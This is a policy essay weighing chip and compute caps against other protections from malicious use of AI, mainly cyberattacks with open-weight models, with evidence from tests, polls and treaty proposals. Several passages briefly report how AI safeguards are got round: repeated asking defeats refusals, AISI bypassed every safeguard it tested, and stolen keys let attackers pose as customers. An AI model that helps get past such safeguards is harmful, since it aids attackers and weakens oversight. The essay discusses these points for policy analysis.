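Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can ban a user or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because users can often undo that training. In AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers met few refusals and got past most of them by asking again.

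AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated break-in to a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how likely they are to succeed in a real attack. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 and weaker than the best closed models.

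Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known software flaws, ahead of leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai had trained it specifically for such work, and a single test can overstate a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on a broader index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests of various abilities, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for.

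These models are too big for one gaming card, but they fit within the limits that some treaty proposals would set. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits each, they take up about 377 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. An attacker could run the model on the eight unmonitored H100s that *If Anyone Builds It* would let a person own, which is half the draft treaties' threshold of 16. Z.ai also makes a faster "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters, which need about 160 gigabytes. The blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run a GLM model of this type costs $5,000 to $15,000.

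Attackers can also pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek. A chip limit that doubled these prices would hardly discourage a criminal hoping for a large ransom.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks with open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. That shows interest, but not successful attacks. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because no company can observe a model running on somebody else's computer.

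### From the frontier to a single gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 gaming card with the best models overall. On several general tests, the small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update of the lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored slightly higher, at 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. The margins of error are several points wide, but the scores show no sign that the lag has grown much beyond a year.

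The gap between small and large models may have shrunk since then. In August 2026 Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, had scored 52 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point above GLM-5.2. This one score doesn't show that the smaller model hacks as well as GLM-5.2, and Tunguz notes that small models know less and have to reason for longer to make up for it.

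Better software accounts for most of this progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale at each date. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth rose by about half, while the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. The scores also come from uncompressed models, and the versions that fit on a laptop usually do slightly worse. Even so, if governments had frozen laptop hardware in 2024, owners would still have got nearly all of this improvement.

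*The Price of Progress* attributes to better algorithms alone a roughly threefold fall each year in the computing needed for a given result. This makes it possible to estimate how long a cap would hold an attacker back. If the cap leaves the attacker with R times less computing power, and the computing needed for the attack falls by a factor of g each year, then

delay in years = log R / log g

| Cut in the attacker's computing power | Needs halve each year | Needs fall threefold | Needs fall fivefold |
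|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

By this calculation, the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia slowed by about 11% for the Chinese market, would have delayed an attacker by less than six weeks. A tenfold cut in speed would delay them by about two years, but it would make a gaming card as slow as a cheap laptop. The formula assumes that speed limits the attacker and that a cap wouldn't slow the improvement of algorithms. If the model doesn't fit in memory, the delay lasts until someone makes a smaller one.

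### The comparison with enriched uranium

The best-known case for controlling chips, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. It argues that threats can deter rival states but not terrorists, who are less predictable, so governments have to keep the means of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. Export controls on uranium, ingredients for chemical weapons and dangerous germs have helped keep catastrophic terrorist attacks rare.

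They think chips suit this approach because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and, like enriched uranium, are very hard to make. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Sellers would need a license that names the chips and the recipient, and would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centers, watch them through cameras that reveal tampering, and check that owners had destroyed the chips they scrapped.

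The comparison between chips and uranium works well for training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of specialized chips from a few factories. It works less well once the model exists. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium, but anyone can copy a finished model for almost nothing, and running a copy takes far less computing than training the model did.

The amount of computing power an attacker needs is also much less stable than the amount of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and physics keeps that figure from falling quickly. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability has fallen fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model in 2025 with a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, yet V3.2 scores about 20 points higher on Epoch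 AI's index, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 8 points apart. So although more computing power makes for a better model at any given time, a fixed limit on computing power doesn't keep the danger at a fixed level.

Besides chip controls, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect unpublished models from theft and block malicious requests. These measures would do more than chip controls against the attackers in Anthropic's reports, who didn't need to train a model.

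### Limits on training and the growth of inference

Some laws set limits based on how much computing is used to train a model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, an American threshold of 10²⁶ that has since been revoked, and Britain's emerging code of practice. None of them counts inference, the computing used to run a trained model. Ansari thinks such thresholds are still useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but not enough on their own.

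A user can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, giving it tools or having it try many times. The gain from repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt has a chance p of success, independently of the others, then after n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 running a model with 30 billion parameters would need about nine hours to make 100 attempts one after another. Halving its memory bandwidth would increase that to about 19 hours. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes, so extra attempts improve its chances by less than this, and they don't help at all with a problem the model can't solve.

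Repeated attempts help an attacker most when they can check each result quickly. A computer can find out in seconds whether a program breaks into a test machine, but each check of a biological plan may take weeks in a laboratory. Extra inference therefore weakens a training limit's protection against cyberattacks more than its protection against biological weapons.

Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used much more computing for each answer. Hardware is becoming better suited to this approach. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only arithmetic speed would have missed much of that growth.

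Inference needs chips, so a strict cap could limit the scale of an attack. One gaming card can run a few agents, but attacking thousands of companies at once takes a data center or many rented machines. A limit on large groups of chips would therefore restrict mass attacks much more than attacks run from a single card.

### Training on gaming cards

A cap on training would fail if developers could use consumer hardware instead. Around 2024, before GPT-5 was released, IAPS simulated what would happen if China stockpiled gaming cards through 2035.

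| Scenario | Assumption | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | China imports cards legally, but not so many that the US tightens its rules | likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy changes little |
| Massive investment | China spends heavily and can still buy freely | implausible, since the US would react; useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | China can buy fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others | better policy could cut the stockpile by about two-thirds |

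In 2025, gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and trained models a third as fast, so the same money would have bought more than three times as much training, not counting electricity, servers and engineers. The gap in speed is widening, which would reduce that advantage to about two times by 2035 if relative prices stayed the same. IAPS forecast that a stockpile could reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. The stockpile would still have at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China was likely to make for itself.

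IAPS advised the US government to keep the exemption for consumer cards for now, because nobody had found a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It recommended watching where the cards go, refusing exports to companies on the US control lists, and withholding the exemption from any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI projects.

Gaming cards have become worse value since then. One American seller recently asked $6,200 for an RTX 5090, about a fifth of the price of an H100. At that price, the same calculation gives the gaming card an advantage of only 1.6 times. Data-center chips have also increased their lead over gaming cards, and the United States may now license sales of the H200 to China. The forecast about GPT-5 is hard to judge. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computing as GPT-4, which is probably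 a smaller increase than IAPS had in mind.

The simulation now matters less for malicious use by small groups. IAPS treated the ability to train another GPT-4 as a significant danger, but today anyone can download a much better model and run it on one card. A stockpile of chips would mainly help a government that wants a private model nobody else controls.

### Training over the internet

Developers can also train a model on chips in many places, which would make a limit on large groups of chips hard to enforce. The sites work separately for a while and then exchange compressed results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens this way, which takes about 6 × 10²² operations. In early 2026 another project, Covenant, trained one with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's speculative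 estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a thousand times as many as Covenant's model took.

It isn't clear whether these projects are catching up. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But Covenant's run came 16 months after Prime Intellect's and was only eight times as large, so it grew no faster than frontier models have been growing.

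Both projects used data-center chips, recruited partners openly and published their results. A secret project would have to find many sites without attracting attention. That would be very hard for a terrorist group but less so for a government. A limit on making or selling data-center chips would restrict such projects, but a limit applied to each building separately could miss them.

### Other protections

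No known study has observed an attack that a chip cap prevented. Export controls have made computing scarcer for Chinese developers, but the effects on their models don't show whether any attacks were prevented. An attack abandoned for lack of chips would leave no public trace. A cap therefore has to be compared with other protections mainly by which attacks each could prevent.

**Safeguards on hosted models** act directly on the best-documented kind of misuse. A company can refuse a request, ban an account, or make customers prove who they are before they use its strongest hacking tools. The UK government says safeguards are improving. In AISI's tests, the time experts needed to find a general way around them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. AISI still found a way around them in every system it tested, and an attacker with a stolen access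 key can pose as a legitimate customer. Safeguards can also block legitimate work by security researchers. Anthropic runs a program that lets verified defenders continue such work, whereas a chip can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

Ansari rated 20 ways of supervising AI as people use it and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Safeguards on hosted models also don't prevent misuse of open-weight ones.

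**Limits on release.** A developer can prevent that problem by not publishing a dangerous model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then published a version for anyone to download, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks gives defenders very little time. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest hacking models closed and make organizations register to use them. A permanent limit protects for longer, but civilians lose the benefits AISI lists, such as keeping data on their own machines and adapting the model to their work. A permanent limit also depends on every capable developer taking part. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly didn't cover open-weight models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

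**DNA synthesis screening.** Many companies that make DNA to order check each order, and often the customer, before they ship it. These checks apply no matter which AI gave the customer advice or what chip it ran on. They also affect far fewer people than a chip cap would, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory orders DNA. But a customer can avoid screening by finding a company that doesn't do it, and the software can miss dangerous orders. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening software missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

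**Software patching.** An attacker gains nothing by finding a flaw that a computer's owner has already fixed. The danger is greatest after a fix is published but before it reaches people's machines. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers could reduce that risk by shipping fixes sooner, whatever chips the attackers have.

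Chatham House argues for combining limits on the computing used for training, restrictions on what people may ask a model to do, and identity checks on cloud customers. An attacker would find it harder to get around all three than any one alone. A chip cap could contribute to such a combination, mainly by delaying the training of new models. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and a cap might lengthen it.

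But defenders need computing power too. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion in 2026, and its chief executive says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. A cap on ordinary hardware could make the hospital's position worse, because it has to check all of its software while the gang needs to find only one way in, and slower chips would delay the larger job more.

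## What the public, researchers and legislatures say

A cap that prevents few attacks might still be acceptable if people care little about what they would lose. American pollsters often asked about AI in 2025 and 2026, but their questions were mostly about selling chips to China, building data centers and slowing AI down, and hardly ever about slower home computers.

### Polls on chips

The polls closest to the subject are *Export Control Toplines* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies opinion on advanced AI; *Disfavored Nation* (2026) from American Compass, a think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China; and *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) from the polling company Verasight.

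| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers | Cost that respondents heard about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 18, 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Support the Chip Security Act? | 60% yes, 15% no, 24% not sure | none |
| The same poll | the same | Restrict chip sales for national security, or help companies sell more? | 64% restrict, 25% sell, 11% not sure | lost sales |
| American Compass, May 1–5, 2026 | 1,000 people, weighted to match registered voters | Sell China the best AI chips, only older ones, or none? | 9% best, 33% older, 58% none | lost market in China |
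| Verasight, April 9–15, 2025 | 1,000 adults | Approve of restricting China's access to critical technologies? | 40% yes, 17% no, 44% neither | none |

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the answers people could choose from. Verasight let people say they neither approved nor disapproved, and that was the most common answer. American Compass gave arguments for both sides but no "not sure" option, so its 58% must include some people without a firm view. The AI Policy Institute described the Chip Security Act in one sentence, as a bill that would make exporters add checks and report signs of diversion. It didn't mention that a location check might end up in graphics cards sold to Americans.

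An export ban would also have almost no effect on American respondents' own use of chips, so high support for a ban is weak evidence that Americans would accept a cap on their own machines.

American Compass also asked supporters of restrictions why they wanted them. Among those who favored a full ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17% chose the argument about winning a race.

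### Polls on slowing AI and on data centers

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac also found more concern about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), so voters share cap supporters' worry about malicious use.

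Some of these polls did include a drawback in the question. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with competition in technology, found that 80% favored keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see slower development as a drawback. A question about more expensive computers or a worse chatbot would have been a much stronger test of their support.

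Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 adults surveyed opposed developing superhuman AI at least until scientists agree it is safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, but it asked respondents about the benefits as well as the risks.

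Opposition to data centers is widespread too. Seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area in May 2026, according to Jones's (2026) Gallup report, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In late November the figure among voters was 57%, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. People can oppose a data center near their home and still want the services it provides. Many opponents also mainly want conditions. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one without AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

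RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) cites a Morning Consult question with a clearer trade-off. In that poll, 45% of respondents would stop building data centers to limit electricity demand, while 38% would keep building them and increase the power supply. The question mentioned a benefit of stopping but not any loss of online services.

None of these polls told respondents what civilian users would give up, so they can't be used to estimate how much loss people would accept. They do show which goals people rank higher, and how easily they change their minds when the alternative changes. A better survey could describe a specific loss, such as a graphics card that is 20% slower, and vary the size of that loss at random. The University of Maryland already asks people to weigh arguments for and against a policy before they answer, for example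 on a treaty against autonomous weapons.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that half of AI users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, but this doesn't measure support for a rule that takes the tools away from everyone. Someone might refuse the money and still vote for the rule, because one person giving up the tools protects nobody.

### Researchers who already lack chips

Budgets already impose something like a cap on academic AI researchers' computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, and most said they would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware. Some complained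 of waiting two or three days for a GPU. Others couldn't train models of more than 7 billion parameters because their machines weren't linked.

Khandelwal and colleagues recruited participants by word of mouth and on social media, which probably attracted dissatisfied people. Their measurements are stronger evidence. They timed short stretches of training on different chips, found the fastest settings for each chip, and calculated how many days the full training run would take.

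| Parameters in the model | Four H100s | Four A100s | Four A6000 workstation cards | Four RTX 3090 gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 days | 18 days | 40 days | 77 days |
| 2.8 billion | 31 days | 71 days | 150 days | 485 days |
| 6.9 billion | 69 days | 170 days | 819 days | 1,769 days |

The A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, so a cap at 4,800 would rule out the chips in the first two columns. A laboratory that had to replace its A100s with A6000s would take about twice as long to train the smallest model, which would be inconvenient. The largest model would take more than two years instead of under six months, which is too long for most doctoral students to plan a thesis around. A cap at 1,600 would also rule out the chips in the last two columns.

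Most researchers share a cluster that belongs to their university, and the university would exceed a limit of about eight H100s per owner. The same limit would look harmless if it applied to each researcher, since few have that many. One Swiss respondent was expecting a national system with 10,000 H100s.

The evidence is less clear on how much science suffers when researchers have fewer chips. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 authors and examined thousands of papers on large AI models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Citations rose with total computing speed, and more weakly with the number of GPUs. This suggests fast chips matter more than many chips, but rich universities also have well-known researchers whose work others would cite anyway. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher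 Scholarly Impact* (2026) takes the opposing view for research on language. Only 38.5% of the 13,921 papers it covers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, so neither study has complete data.

Scientists in other fields depend on powerful chips through AI services. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a survey in which scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. The study, published in September, is by Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and Google, which sells such AI tools. The 637 respondents came from online panels that may attract frequent AI users (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

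These scientists could lose roughly seven hours a week if a rollback, though not a freeze, shut down hosted AI. Their discoveries would not fall in proportion. Hall reports that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

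Most other workers would lose much less. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. The 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved. A majority could therefore vote for a severe cap without noticing much change in their own working week.

### Companies and hobbyists

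Companies with more direct interests have argued over the same rules. In April 2025 Anthropic supported the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports and asked for the exemption to be set below 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could split up their orders. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling tall tales about smuggling. Each company's position matches its commercial interest, though that doesn't make either of them wrong about smuggling. Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic buys large numbers of them and competes with Chinese developers who also want them.

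Hobbyists care more about control over their own machines. Some of them commented on the July 2026 blog post defending Plan A and its inspections. One, who had built a home computer from cheap used server parts, feared that a fixed limit would eventually cover such machines and wanted an exemption for anything that runs from a normal household outlet. A US outlet supplies up to about 1,800 watts, enough for four 350-watt H100s with a total of 320 gigabytes of memory. Those could run the smaller version of GLM-5.3, so the exemption would also cover a capable attacker.

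Another commenter would have preferred hardware from 10 or 20 years ago to a modern chip with some functions disabled. Engineers have tried the second approach, slowing AI while leaving everything else at full speed. That might suit gamers, but people who share the commenter's view would find it more intrusive than older hardware, because somebody else would be deciding what their computer may do. Other readers replied that the plan does not restrict today's consumer graphics cards and that few people would ever notice it. Because people chose whether to comment, the thread is useful for finding objections but not for judging how common they are.

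### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has made something close to the hobbyists' view law. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on April 16, 2025. It protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes, and its definition of the term covers software, sensors and online platforms as well as chips.

Under Montana's act, a government restriction that infringes on property rights or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act counts an interest as compelling only if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that lawyers call this strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply.

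Suppose Montana banned graphics cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more to prevent hacking. A court would probably accept that stopping serious attacks is a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that the ban was necessary and that narrower measures wouldn't work. The court would probably strike down the ban, partly because many attackers use hosted models and don't need a fast card. The state would have a better chance with a limit on very large groups of chips, which would affect few owners and do more to restrict the training of new models.

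The act gives four examples of compelling interests: risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centers. The list omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it isn't exhaustive. The last example lets officials address some of the complaints that make data centers unpopular.

If an AI system that makes important decisions controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, the act also requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy, though only after starting to use the system. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI. That draft would also have let the government restrict computers only for public health or safety, so legislators weakened the safety duty but gave the government more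 possible reasons to restrict them.

Montana's act binds only state and local government, so American export rules still apply there, as would a federal cap. Since most proposals for chip caps are national or international, the act would block very few of them. In 2025, legislators in Ohio took up a bill that resembled Montana's, and legislators in New Hampshire took up a proposal that would have put the right into the state constitution, where a later legislature could not remove it without the voters' approval.

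## Arguments and models that weigh loss against protection

A Montana court reviewing a chip limit would have to ask whether the limit was necessary and whether something narrower would work. The people who propose such limits disagree on both questions, mostly because they fear different things. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone will accept losses that stopping hackers would not justify.

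### Dismantling the supply chain

The AI researcher David Krueger makes the most drastic proposal, which is to close the most advanced chip factories and have governments buy back existing AI chips. He argues mainly that this would protect freedom. As dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, governments will be tempted to watch everyone to find the few people building it. Or a disaster may surprise them, and they may start bombing data centers. If the chips were gone, governments would have far less to look for. They might have to monitor the specialists who know how to make advanced chips, but they could leave everyone else alone.

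Krueger thinks the plan is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. It would work less well every year, as more chips and stronger open-weight models spread.

Krueger accepts the loss of ten years of progress in AI hardware and expects consumers to miss little except AI. One reader objected that medicine, finance, science and engineering depend on computing power, and that closing such a large industry by force would itself require an authoritarian state. Another answered that the target was AI, not computing in general. A third asked whether TSMC would have to close completely, since Krueger seems to expect phones and laptops to stay on sale.

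What civilians would lose depends mostly on the answer to that last question. Nvidia's best data-center chip of 2016, the P100, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 340. A limit at that level on every kind of chip would rule out the 2024 laptop chip in the device table and barely allow the PlayStation 5. The rollback could therefore avoid affecting consumers only if it applied specifically to data-center AI chips, and then hospitals, weather services and laboratories would bear most of the loss. Krueger's point about surveillance is a better argument for acting early than for returning to the chips of ten years ago.

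### A limit of 16 H100s

The draft treaty that would start supervision at 16 H100-equivalents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Summary*, owners would have to move any larger group of AI chips into a monitored facility. MIRI chose the limit to exempt most household use. It estimates that 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

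Measured by TPP, the same limit in gaming cards is

16 × 15,840 = 253,440

253,440 / 5,285 ≈ 48 RTX 4090s

At their launch price of $1,599, those 48 cards would cost about $77,000, but they would be much worse than 16 H100s at training a large model. An RTX 4090 exchanges data at about 64 gigabytes per second and an H100 at 900, so sending 140 gigabytes of adjustments takes about 2.2 seconds instead of 0.16. The gaming cards' memory is also split into 24 gigabytes per card. For running many copies of a small model, the two groups are nearly equal, because the gaming cards have 90% of the H100s' combined memory bandwidth. A rule based only on TPP would therefore overstate the danger of gaming cards for training but not for this kind of inference.

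Few households would come near the limit either way. Forty-eight RTX 4090s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a dozen American household outlets can supply.

The treaty would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and it would ban any run above 10²⁴. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training.

Most people would notice the loss slowly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system based on this draft treaty in which everyone could keep using existing AI models, because Barnett, who works at MIRI, doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But the treaty would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of training general AI. Narrow work such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation could continue. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the agreement would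 mean giving up some beneficial AI, cost industry money, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

### Caps on training and running AI

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes much looser limits. It would cap all the computing that goes into an AI model's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

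The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each training limit if they could run at their full 16-bit rate.

| Limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: inspectors must approve the run | 10²² | 7 days |
| MIRI: ban on further training of a finished model | 10²³ | 73 days |
| MIRI: ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Aguirre: developers must report the run | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
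| Aguirre: cap | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years |

A patient small laboratory could break the rules MIRI proposes, so MIRI's proposal needs inspectors or some other way to see what such laboratories do, while Aguirre's needs only a few large companies to cooperate.

Aguirre's cap was above any existing model in March 2025, but Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 had reached half of it by that summer. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed the cap around the end of 2025. In that case, the cap was close to a freeze at first but would now require a rollback to smaller training runs.

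In return, Aguirre promises "Tool AI". Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems combine great ability, broad scope and independence, and that AI lacking at least one of these can give society nearly everything it wants. AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can wait for the benefits of superintelligence, while a disaster would be permanent.

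The weakness of this argument is that some people would die before the delay ended. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, and nobody knows how many of those deaths more advanced AI could have prevented.

### Plan A

Plan A would allow more progress than MIRI's treaty, but under close supervision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends the plan but does not predict it. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* says the plan is partly meant as a minimum standard against which voters can judge politicians' proposals.

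Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data center chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt them.

Under the plan, governments would restrict phones and home computers only if output of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model takes 5% to 10% of today's phones and computers. If output doubled, it would take only 2.5% to 5%. If governments chose tradable permits over a redesign of the chips, buyers wouldn't need a license, but they would pay for the permits through higher prices.

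Those percentages also depend on software. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, after five years a model as good as today's best would take 0.02% to 0.04% of today's phones and computers. The best models would have improved by then, so this matters less for governments competing for the lead than for attackers, who need only a model that is good enough for their purpose.

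Plan A could speed this up, because it would make AI companies publish their research to prevent any one company or country from getting far ahead. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Published research would help those companies catch up, but anyone with hidden chips could read it too.

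The plan's largest direct harm to civilians may be its ban on training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but doubts that companies would still give models away by then. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and giving away one that cost $10 billion would be very expensive.

### The comparison with medicines

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander defends Plan A by comparing AI chips to addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The American factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and hardly anyone thinks these rules have turned the country into a surveillance state. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce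 because chips are made in fewer factories, owned by bigger companies.

Alexander's very rough guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Alexander first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison is good evidence that governments can track a product closely without watching everyone. But Alexander admits that the drug rules burden users, with more forms for doctors, missed prescriptions for patients and occasional severe shortages. A laboratory or hospital that needs AI chips would be in the same position as those patients, even if factories and data centers did most of the paperwork. Plan A would also limit how fast AI improves, whereas drug regulators don't try to stop medicines from improving.

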